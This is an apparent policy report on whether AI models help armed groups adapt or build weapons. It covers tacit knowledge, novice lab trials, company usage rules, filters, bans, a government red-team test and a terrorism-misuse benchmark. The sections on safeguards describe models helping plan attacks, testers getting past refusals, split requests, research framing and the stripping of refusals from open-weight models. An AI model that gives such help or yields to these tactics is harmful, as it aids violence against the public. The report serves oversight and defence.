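An armed group with a very capable AI model still has to get parts, pay for them, build something reliable and test it without being caught. The table gives a judgement on seven constraints. The evidence is thinnest on how well today's models can teach hands-on skill.

| Constraint | Effect of AI | Weighs more on |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and components | Eases the search for suppliers but provides no goods | Building from nothing |
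| Money | Eases it slightly | Building from nothing |
| Manufacturing quality | Makes it matter more, once the software is good | Adaptation, because few projects that start from nothing get far enough for it to matter |
| Hands-on skill | Eases it a little | Building from nothing |
| Safe places to test | Simulation may reduce the number of live tests | Building from nothing |
| Secrecy | Removes some risks and adds others | Building from nothing |
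| Telling a right answer from a wrong one | Makes it matter more | Building from nothing |

### Parts, money and workmanship

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon: uranium or plutonium, scientists, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the device. AI could do some of the scientists' calculations, but it can't supply the uranium or the processing plants. An armed group that builds any weapon from scratch has similar needs on a smaller scale. A group that already makes rockets has most of what it needs to improve them, so materials are less of an obstacle.

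AI can reduce the office work of procurement. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find foreign suppliers and intermediaries and to draft tenders and emails. The manager also used browser automation to hand over price comparisons and record-keeping that would normally take a clerk a lot of time. An armed group's buyer could save time in the same way, but would still need money, someone to take delivery, and a way to get shipments past naval patrols.

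More money helps a group only if it can buy what the group lacks. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars and still failed to make a working biological weapon. AI might save a group some money, because subscriptions are cheap compared with engineers' wages. CSIS also expects AI to help terrorist groups raise funds through fraud, such as fake charities and online scams, though it notes that these groups are generally worse at fraud than professional criminals.

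Workmanship becomes more important as software improves. In the invented example, raising Group B's hands-on skill from 0.7 to 0.8 raises its chance of success by 1.6 percentage points without AI and by 6.4 points with it. The Houthis' early home-made weapons were visibly rougher than the Iranian originals, and better guidance software would not have fixed that. AI could help a workshop write specifications and inspection forms like the ones the Islamic State used, but workers would still have to follow them.

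### Does the argument from tacit knowledge apply to software?

Research on nuclear weapons provides one of the main reasons to doubt that AI can replace experienced weapons engineers. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of these weapons and the recollections of their designers that design relied heavily on skill that existed in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology, even if it had kept the documents.

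In The Independent, the two researchers gave the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists thought the hard part of building an atomic bomb would be producing the uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

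If weapons skill can't be written down, a model trained mainly on written material should lack much of it, and a group could not get it by asking the model questions. This is a good argument about explosives, engines and unfamiliar materials, but it is much weaker for software, because a program is explicit knowledge that anyone can copy exactly, run and observe. A programmer who makes a mistake in a simulator loses only minutes and can try again. Good programmers do have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which part of a system is likely to fail. But coding agents now write working flight software for simulated drones, so they either have enough of this knowledge or can work without it.

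The argument that groups still need hands-on expertise is stronger once the software has to run on a real device. A technician may notice from a sound or a slight movement that a part is loose, but not think to mention it to a model. A group that gets its code quickly could also underestimate the remaining engineering, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did.

Some tacit knowledge may be tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, quoted in Physics Today, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". AI might help with the part that people could put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used models to put expert tutors' unwritten methods into words, then gave different versions of this guidance to novice tutors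 responding to students' mistakes.

Tutors work in words, so this is weak evidence about manual skills. But an armed group with one experienced engineer might preserve more of what that person knows. That would help a group that is adapting weapons, but a group starting from nothing may have no expert to learn from.

### Laboratory trials with novices

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The researchers turned off the models'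 safety filters, so those filters can't explain the result.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

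Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This fits the tacit knowledge argument, since a video lets a beginner watch how someone else does a task by hand.

One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that an OpenAI model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That ability did not make many novices competent in the laboratory. The same could happen with weapons, so a high score in a drone simulator is a poor guide to what a beginner could build.

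The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If the same is true of engineering, AI should help most with the software part of adaptation.

The review also cites critics who think researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier and that trials like this one understate the risk. They could be right about current models, which are much better than those of mid-2025. There is little newer evidence on physical skill. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The company acknowledges that this can't measure tacit knowledge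 or troubleshooting, and says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

A biology trial with beginners is better evidence about building weapons from scratch than about adapting existing ones, because a weapons technician with years of workshop experience does not need a model to teach basic manual skills.

### Testing and secrecy

Testing a weapon can kill the people doing it or reveal them to their enemies. Byman and Subrahmanian of CSIS argue that this discourages terrorist groups from experimenting, because each round of tests gives intelligence agencies more chances to find them. A failure also wastes scarce materials and embarrasses the group. Simulation lets a group find some faults indoors, but it doesn't remove the need for live tests. The Yemen cell used simulation, and its only known launch still apparently failed.

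A group with AI help still needs somewhere to test its weapons, and a cell in a city can't fire a rocket the way a movement that controls a desert can. This is usually a bigger problem for a group building a weapon from scratch, because it has more to test and no earlier version to rely on in the meantime. Someone making a small change to a commercial drone may need only a field and a few minutes.

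AI can make it easier to keep a project secret by reducing the number of people involved. Broekaert and Clarke apply the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's argument in *The Terrorists' Dilemma* that a group has to communicate to organise, but its messages help the authorities find it. The Islamic State ran this risk when it sought help from outside engineers and suppliers. A group that gets the same help from a model avoids some of those contacts.

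But questions to a chatbot can become evidence. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old suspected of planning attacks in Vienna. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Anthropic likewise discovered the Yemen cell through the cell's use of Claude.

A group can avoid leaving records with an AI company by running an open-weight model on its own computer. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing this advantage on the group's chat server. Open-weight models are often less capable, so a group that uses them may get worse help in exchange for privacy. Running a model privately also doesn't hide shipments, workshops or explosions, and a group that builds weapons from scratch usually needs more of all three than one that adapts existing weapons.

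### Knowing when the AI is wrong

A group that gets more technical advice also has more to check. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices had trouble getting accurate answers to specific problems, and over the eight weeks they became less convinced that AI was helping them. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but when a model is usually right, people may stop checking its answers, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

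A group adapting a weapon can compare the result with the original. If a rocket flies worse with new software, the group can go back to the old version. A group building from nothing has no working version to return to, and if its device fails the first test, it may have hundreds of untested decisions to reconsider.

Code is easier to check than advice about materials or assembly because a programmer can run it immediately. Someone still has to decide what counts as success, and Boko Haram's AI units included weapons specialists who could do that.

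### Distrust and doctrine

Some groups are slow to use AI even when it could help them. Klepper (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Making nightmares into reality*, that militant groups were experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it. Some of their members also object to it on religious grounds or fear surveillance.

In Asia Times, the terrorism scholar Sara Harmouch draws on propaganda, guides and strategic writing from al-Qaeda and the Islamic State to compare how the two groups think about AI. The Islamic State wants visible results quickly, and its supporters are often young people who are comfortable with new tools. Al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations and believes endurance can defeat an enemy with better technology. In 2025, a foundation that supports al-Qaeda published Arabic translations of Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war. Al-Qaeda's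 online supporters have also worried about deepfakes infiltrating their discussions, and some have said using AI for religious research shows ignorance.

Some Islamic State supporters have also had religious doubts about using AI. After some used it to make a news bulletin about the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, others asked whether they should use tools trained on unbelievers' data. Supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos, apparently because of a religious ban on creating lifelike beings. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared learning about AI a religious duty for every Muslim. Its publisher withdrew that ruling, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but left the magazine's practical advice in place.

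That advice was not very useful for making weapons. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine's articles showed a shallow understanding of AI and did not discuss using it to plan or carry out attacks.

However, a group's public writing is a poor guide to what its engineers do in private. Former members of ISWAP say that foreign trainers began teaching their commanders to use AI in about 2023, two years before the magazine's ruling. Al-Qaeda has been more cautious about AI, but Indian investigators allege that an engineer in a cell associated with its South Asian branch used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. They blame the cell for a car bombing that killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025.

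Doctrine therefore seems to affect how quickly a movement adopts AI more than whether its members use it. It probably slows developing new weapons more than adapting existing ones, because leaders must commit people and money to a new weapon for years. An engineer adapting an existing weapon can sometimes turn to AI on their own, although Boko Haram's leaders restricted access to prevent that.

### The sceptics' case

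In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin find limited evidence that generative AI changes the nature of terrorism or makes terrorists much more capable. In their view, terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable, and easy to get and adapt. Terrorists are good at finding new uses for everyday objects, as the Provisional IRA did with a gadget sold to motorists, but they rarely work at the frontier of knowledge. Researchers have imagined many AI-designed attack methods without showing how a group would turn a chatbot's answer into a working attack method.

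The three also point to earlier false alarms. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and President Obama warned in 2009 about cyberattacks by al-Qaeda. Meanwhile, terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Exaggerating a threat also diverts governments' limited money and attention.

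Poor internet access is another obstacle. Only 13 per cent of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, and fewer than 20 per cent in Mozambique, although both countries face serious terrorist threats. Poor access limits an organisation less than an individual, as Boko Haram's solar-powered AI room shows.

Byman and Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, also expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so many groups have little reason to try anything complicated. Their members are seldom elite scientists or engineers. Plots often collapse because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and AI can't provide the trust and practical experience that a group needs.

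Neither assessment uses the evidence from Nigeria or Yemen. The CTC Sentinel article came out two months before Juelich published her study and four months before Anthropic's report. The CSIS report appeared in July, the same month as Juelich's study, and does not mention either case. It quotes the CTC Sentinel article's warning about speculative scenarios, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

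The newer evidence weakens the claim that terrorists' use of AI for weapons is mostly hypothetical. A footnote in the CTC Sentinel article cites unpublished work by Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists were not using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. The former Boko Haram members describe using it to meet operational needs. But the new cases don't refute the sceptics' main conclusion about capability, because nobody has measured how much AI improved Boko Haram's weapons, and the Yemen cell is not known to have fielded a weapon developed with AI help.

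Much of the sceptics' case is about whether AI will lead to new kinds of attack, so it casts more doubt on AI helping groups build weapons from nothing than on AI helping them adapt existing ones. A group that wants its existing rockets to fail less often is looking for a cheap, reliable improvement, which a coding agent may provide. Byman and Subrahmanian partly agree, writing that AI's great benefits include letting less-trained people do work once reserved for experts, and that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

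The sceptics are right that a group with no interest in better weapons will gain little from AI, but the popularity of guns and bombs doesn't show that groups lack this interest. If AI helped a group make its bombs twice as reliable, analysts would still record its attacks as bombings, and the 80 per cent figure would hardly change.

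## Can AI companies withhold this kind of help?

AI companies can recognise a request for a complete weapon more easily than a request for help with part of one. The purpose is clear when someone asks how to build a bomb, but a farmer with a crop-spraying drone, a student or a weapons engineer could each ask why a small aircraft drifts in the wind. This is called the dual-use problem, because the same knowledge has both harmless and harmful uses.

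Anthropic called the Moscow procurement manager's price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches "individually mundane". In discussing biological research, the company also notes that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated, so the people who are easiest to catch may be the least dangerous. Groups have also disguised or divided their requests. In an Iranian spyware case, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user divided the work.

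Intent may be visible only across many requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who ask a model about flight software works for an armed group, and that this person is twice as likely as any other user to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the user works for an armed group is still only about 1 in 50,000, so a company that judges each question separately learns very little. After ten questions the chance is about 1 per cent, and after 17 it is 57 per cent, provided each question is independent evidence. In reality, suspicion should grow more slowly, because a keen amateur rocket builder also asks many similar questions.

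### What the companies forbid

The companies' rules already cover adapting weapons. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Anthropic's weapons clause, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), forbids developing ways to deliver weapons, evading controls on buying them and making high-yield explosives.

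Google's wording is more general. It told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, that it bans outputs that enable dangerous activities and would cause real-world harm, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that SpaceXAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, told GAO it had configured its model to refuse requests with harmful intent, even when that intent is hidden.

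These rules still allow some military and industrial customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not exclude any industry as a whole, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms for supplying the American military, including a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. A company therefore has to judge who is asking and why, as well as what they are asking for.

### What each defence can catch

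A model's trained refusals work best when the request reveals a harmful purpose. OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. But a request to fix an error in position-estimating code may contain no sign of illicit intent.

Automatic filters check requests and answers separately from the model, so they can block a reply that the model would have given. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had recently launched filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It did not say how much weapons work they catch or how often they block legitimate work. They will probably work better for explosives than for weapons development, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about making explosives.

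Under Anthropic's strict biology filters, a researcher planning bird flu experiments could get help only from the company's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that this help was mainly clerical. To achieve this, the company had to restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions on its stronger models. The filters still let through a full grant application for work on relatives of the smallpox virus because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same findings could help someone trying to strengthen one.

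Investigators can review an account's whole history and any linked accounts, so they can find patterns that no single request would show. Anthropic found all four of its weapons-development cases through internal investigations. But investigations take time, and the Yemen cell had already fired its rocket and built its offline toolkit before the company banned it. Investigators also can't read conversations the company hasn't kept or see what a user does with a competitor's model.

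Regional restrictions keep out people who won't go to much trouble, but both Russian groups in Anthropic's weapons cases got around them. The restrictions also affect everyone else in a country. A company would have had to cut off Nigeria to keep out Boko Haram this way, and the group's contacts abroad could still have run its accounts. SpaceXAI told GAO that paid American accounts, the kind the investigators used, carry less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but GAO still got what it wanted from Grok.

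A banned group keeps the code it has saved, as in Yemen, and may soon regain access. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that supplied AI models to virologists in countries where the company doesn't offer its services. The operator regained access within days. A ban might disrupt a small weapons cell more, because it has no such business behind it, but Anthropic doesn't say how long bans delayed any of the weapons projects.

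If companies don't share what they find, a banned user can take the same question to a competitor. The virology platform used a more permissive model for some requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic says that when it found weapons developers were also using other companies' services, it told those companies. GNET reports that nearly all AI labs, or their parent companies, belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body with a working group on AI.

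But GNET's comparison of system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, shows that companies differ in how they treat extremism. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists it as a category of forbidden content, and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a test scenario. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines the term in those cards. Sharing helps a company recognise a known group, but the company must still decide which ordinary robotics questions to refuse.

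### GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, and it published the results on 18 November. Investigators randomly selected two of the chatbots to test on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and tested the other two on an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

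GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four chatbots tested gave information that someone could use in an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The tests triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past them using common techniques. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the attack plans largely viable. The plans still contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

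GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It says AI turned the information into plans within hours rather than weeks or months, but it didn't test that comparison. When Anthropic objected that nobody had tried the same task without AI, GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The tests are therefore good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards, but they don't measure how much AI helped. They also can't show which chatbot was safest, because GAO tested each only once and used different scenarios.

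OpenAI's response is more revealing about adaptation. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and, according to FedScoop, identified three that fell short of its policies. GAO still obtained information for an attack. Those three answers may have been enough, or the investigators may have supplied much of the plan themselves. Or some of the acceptable answers may have been useful too, in which case a company could apply its rules correctly to every answer and still help with an attack. OpenAI says a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests that had led to the three bad answers.

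The companies were slow to act against the investigators' accounts. One suspended an account only after testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, which does little good once the user has read them. GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were a safety measure or an error.

GAO made no recommendations because it tested private products, and it normally addresses recommendations to government agencies. It said in an earlier note on the malicious use of generative AI that safeguards require continuous development and significant resources. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, wants AI companies to build better safeguards before release, provide regular updates and tell the police about illegal activity, according to IBTimes UK.

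### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with governments and technology companies, published a broader pilot test in July 2026. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes it in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). The team tested 27 models. Of these, 23 were open-weight and four were closed, so users could reach those four only through a service the developer controls. The team graded almost 2,500 responses covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had identified.

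Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. Some prompts included a stated wish to cause harm, some gave no harmful purpose, and some gave research as the stated purpose. The team judged whether an answer gave usable help by comparing it with what automated web searches could find.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused fully | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal but then gave the content | 15% |
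| Responses that gave usable help beyond web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user presented the same request as research | 42% |
| Requests about explosives that models refused | About 80% |
| Compliance with requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations | About two-thirds |
| Compliance by two open-weight models without safeguards | 89% and 100% |

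Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) ranks Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with two models whose safeguards third parties had removed. The models with safeguards removed account for little of the poor overall result. If every model was given the same number of prompts, leaving them out would raise the share of full refusals only from 57 per cent to about 61 per cent.

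The benchmark measures uplift by how much an answer adds to the results of a web search. It doesn't measure whether a person could do more with the answer, which is what matters for armed groups. But Hadley regards the figures as a minimum, because real users can ask follow-up questions.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test models for terrorist misuse before release, separately from other dangers, and to publish the results. Hadley says the tests should measure how readily a model helps separately from how useful its help is. This distinction is sensible because a model that answers every request but gives bad advice needs a different remedy from one that gives excellent advice to a few users. His organisation offers to help developers with the testing, so it has an interest in the outcome.

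### What the tests say about engineering help

Neither test measured how well a model can help a workshop improve a weapon. GAO asked for attack plans, and the benchmark excluded long conversations and tool use, so it didn't cover the way the Yemen cell worked with a coding agent. Juelich presents the GAO results alongside her interviews with former Boko Haram members. Their accounts make misuse for attack planning more plausible, but GAO's findings still aren't evidence about engineering.

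The tests are more useful for showing how safeguards fail. Models in the benchmark refused most questions about explosives, a danger developers had expected. They did much worse on some less familiar topics, which suggests that good results on explosives don't reliably predict how models handle engineering requests.

The effect of the user's stated purpose is more troubling. Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers test whether users can defeat safeguards by changing their stated intent. For explosives, a developer could make the model refuse dangerous details whatever reason the user gives. This would make no sense for drone stability, because the model would have to refuse everyone who wants a drone to fly properly.

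But when safeguards fail on an engineering request, the answer may still be of little use. A plan can help an attacker even if it contains some mistakes, whereas one mistake in guidance software can make a rocket miss. To judge how dangerous engineering help is, evaluators need to test whether the result works as well as whether the model agreed to provide it.

### Open-weight models

Filters, investigations and bans depend on someone controlling access to the model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Hadley thinks people can probably remove the refusals from any open-weight model, although this can make the model perform worse. He knows of no major developer that has published a test of how well its model's safeguards resist removal.

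Removing a model's refusals matters most for recognisably dangerous requests, such as those about explosives. An unmodified model may still answer requests that look like ordinary robotics. The model's capability, rather than its refusals, may therefore limit how much it helps with adaptation.

Closed models still had an advantage in mid-2026. Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's best models in the drone simulations, and Hadley cites a similar gap in a joint British and American government test of cyberattacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. One of the Chinese weapons developers whom Anthropic banned had run a model on an internal network but also used Claude. People would have less reason to evade Anthropic's restrictions if their own models were as helpful.

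AI companies can withhold their best help for now, at least from groups they detect. But Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up, and once a good enough model is in circulation, nobody can withdraw it. Safeguards on closed models may therefore delay, but not prevent, an armed group's access to a given level of engineering help.

A model's size is another, weaker obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, and Hadley notes that this makes it too large to run on the hardware a person would have at home. But a group could rent access from a company that runs the model on its own servers. Hadley wants these companies to check customers who run models without safeguards at large scale. These checks would restore some of the control the developer gave up, but only in countries where companies carry them out.

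He also argues that an open-weight model without safeguards is close to an ideal terrorist technology, since terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and reliable. That description fits a small model better than one of the largest, which needs expensive servers and a specialist to maintain them. A group using a large model would therefore still lack expertise, though of a different kind. A movement that governs territory might be able to provide both the servers and the specialist.

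Hadley does not want to ban open-weight models. They let organisations keep their data private and save money, and they give countries without leading AI companies more control over the technology. He recommends that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before release. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he recommends that they consider a controlled release or no release. But if he is right that all such safeguards are probably removable, following this advice could prevent the open release of every highly capable model until someone invents better safeguards.

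### The costs of restriction

Even an accurate filter would block many innocent people. Suppose a million people ask about flight software and ten of them work for armed groups. A filter that blocked nine of those ten and 1 per cent of everyone else would block about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each person it caught working for an armed group.

Denying help to legitimate users might be justified for instructions on high-yield explosives, because the possible harm is severe and relatively few people need them. It is much harder to justify for flight software. The people affected would include students in rocket clubs, hobbyists and companies that make drones for farmers or rescue teams. An armed group would lose only the help it couldn't get from an open-weight model, a textbook or an adviser.

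Restrictions are especially awkward for humanitarian deminers, who need to identify munitions and understand how they work. Former ISWAP members say they asked chatbots about unexploded munitions too. Deminers also tend to work where armed groups have fought, so both their questions and their location may look suspicious. A professional shouldn't rely on a chatbot when handling a live bomb, but might reasonably use one to translate a manual or sort survey data.

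Companies could verify demining charities and manufacturers and then give them wider access. GNET notes that AI labs already use limited-access partner programmes to manage catastrophic risks. Identity checks would suit established organisations better than individuals, such as a teenager with a drone kit. A convincing front company, like the one the Islamic State used, could also pass these checks.

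People whom the safeguards stop by mistake have some protections. Anthropic says that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user broke its rules, and OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions. But an appeal is little use to someone who needs help urgently, such as a student whose robot has to work the next day.

Investigating accounts can spare legitimate users these refusals, but it intrudes on their privacy. If the imaginary filter sent accounts to investigators instead of blocking them, the investigators would have to examine about 10,000 innocent people's accounts to find nine members of armed groups. Those accounts might contain trade secrets, medical questions or political opinions. If companies shared their suspicions too freely, one mistake could also lock somebody out of several services.

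Heavy monitoring may also encourage people to use models that nobody monitors. A company that restricts robotics too broadly could therefore inconvenience thousands of engineers and lose track of the few people it most wants to find.

The most defensible approach for AI companies is probably to refuse help with high-yield explosives and with work that users say is for weapons, keep helping with ordinary robotics, and investigate accounts that show several separate signs of a weapons project. Some armed groups would still get help adapting weapons. To stop nearly all of them, companies would have to treat much of ordinary engineering as suspicious, and even then they could not stop a group that runs its own model.

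## What should counterterrorism planners do differently?

Counterterrorism planners should assume that some armed groups have engineering help from AI, because AI companies can't block all of it. Planners should watch new groups and individuals and guard dangerous materials if AI mainly lets people build weapons from scratch, since the danger could then come from almost anyone. If AI mainly helps groups adapt existing weapons, the largest gains go to organisations that have hardware, suppliers and places to test, and intelligence agencies already know these organisations.

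| Planning question | If AI mainly helps people build from nothing | If AI mainly helps adaptation | Support for the adaptation answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to watch first | New groups and individuals | Armed groups with hardware but few programmers | Inference; the known weapons developers already understood their hardware |
| Does a shortage of engineers reassure? | Hardly at all | Less than before, if the missing skill is software | Evidence from Yemen and from drone simulations |
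| How warning time changes | Long projects may get shorter | Groups use captured weapons sooner and may fix failures faster | Former fighters' accounts for captured weapons; inference for failures |
| What to control | Dangerous materials | Parts that better software can't replace | Inference |
| What recovered software can show | Whether a beginner could have made it | How quickly a group is improving, and with whose help | Inference |
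| How to defend | Prepare for unfamiliar weapons | Update defences against familiar weapons more often | Inference, partly from cyberattacks |

Most documented cases involve adaptation, so its consequences deserve working through in detail.

### Which groups should rank highest?

If AI lowers the expertise needed to adapt existing weapons, the groups that gain most are those that have plenty of hardware but few software engineers, and want better weapons. A large arsenal alone is a poor guide to which groups will gain, since a group with a generous sponsor may already have all the engineers it can use.

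The Century Foundation sorts groups by whether they can already build advanced weapons from imported parts ("post-breakout") or cannot yet do so ("pre-breakout"). It thinks outsiders have some chance of holding back a pre-breakout group, while restraining a post-breakout one takes far more resources and carries greater risks. In Africa, it gives priority to al-Shabaab and to Islamist factions in Sudan's army. Al-Shabaab would become an even higher priority if it began using Iranian-designed roadside bombs or shooting down American drones.

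AI gives planners a reason to rank armed groups on two lists, one for defence and one for prevention. Post-breakout groups such as the Houthis should top the defence list because they can probably turn better software into destructive power soonest. Pre-breakout groups should top the prevention list because AI might bring their breakout forward and governments can still act to prevent it.

Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026) compare al-Shabaab with the Nigerian factions in the Lawfare podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar who had recently visited Mogadishu, thought al-Shabaab was somewhat behind in using AI. Members who learned about drones from the Houthis are now teaching others, and any organisation struggles to absorb two new technologies at once. Heavy American air strikes have also made the group wary of phones and the internet.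 The lag is only partly reassuring, because al-Shabaab will have more hardware for AI to improve once the drone training is over.

Groups that already attack often should also rank highly. Bacon guesses that AI makes some groups 5 or 10 per cent better at some activities, perhaps 20 per cent. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, citing the Global Terrorism Index, reports that ISWAP carried out 92 attacks in 2025, killing 384 people, up from 20 attacks in 2024. Nothing shows that AI caused the rise. But if AI made that many attacks 10 per cent deadlier, about 38 more people would die each year. A group that has never attacked anyone would need a much larger improvement to do as much extra harm.

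Bacon makes an exception for organisations "born in the AI era", which could design their procedures around AI from the start. Nobody knows whether such organisations will develop faster, so planners shouldn't ignore new groups.

### Does a shortage of engineers still reassure?

Analysts should ask which skills a group lacks, as well as how many engineers it has. A shortage of programmers is no longer a good reason to expect slow progress on guidance software, because coding agents can write so much of it. It is still reassuring if a group has few people who understand engines or explosives, since AI has shown much less ability to replace them.

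Experts are still useful to armed groups that have AI. Juelich says on the podcast that Boko Haram's main limitation in using AI was a lack of technical experts and people proficient with the tools.

Hands-on skill counts for more once the software is good, so a group that uses AI may lose more when the person who makes the parts work together is arrested or defects. Governments could try to persuade such people to leave.

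### How much warning will planners get?

Warning time is the interval between the first detectable sign of a weapons effort and its use in an attack. The clearest evidence that AI shortens it is about captured weapons. Juelich's interviewees said they used to wait for Islamic State contacts to answer questions about unfamiliar equipment, or for a trainer to arrive, but later took captured weapons back to camp and asked a chatbot. This probably also removed some messages and journeys that an intelligence agency might have noticed.

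The effect on testing is more speculative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rocket fails five tests before it works and that an agency detects the first failure. After each failure, the group spends six weeks finding the fault and two weeks fixing it, so the agency has 40 weeks to intervene before the rocket works. If AI cuts the diagnosis to one week, the agency has 15 weeks. If better diagnosis also prevents two of the failures, the agency has nine weeks and fewer tests to observe.

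Wrong diagnoses would give planners more warning, because the group would fail more often and more visibly. Neither the Yemen case nor the study of German robot engineers shows that AI speeds up correct diagnosis. Shorter warning is a risk to plan for, although nobody has yet measured it.

Agencies could start by recording the time between a group's weapons tests. A sudden drop in that time might mean the group has new technical help, whether from AI or a foreign adviser.

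The calculation also assumes that diagnosis time limits how often the group can test. If each test uses up a rocket motor and a replacement takes eight weeks to arrive, the group can still test only once every eight weeks, however quickly it finds the fault.

### Why parts matter more

When software no longer holds a group back, a shortage of parts may do so instead, and intercepting parts would then delay the group more. This is a theoretical inference, as nobody has compared the effect of seizing parts before and after a group adopted AI.

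The Yemen cell was developing software for a cheap commercial computer, which suggests that groups may not always need specialised electronics. Controls on such electronics could therefore become less useful, even as controls on engines, rocket motors and explosive materials become more important.

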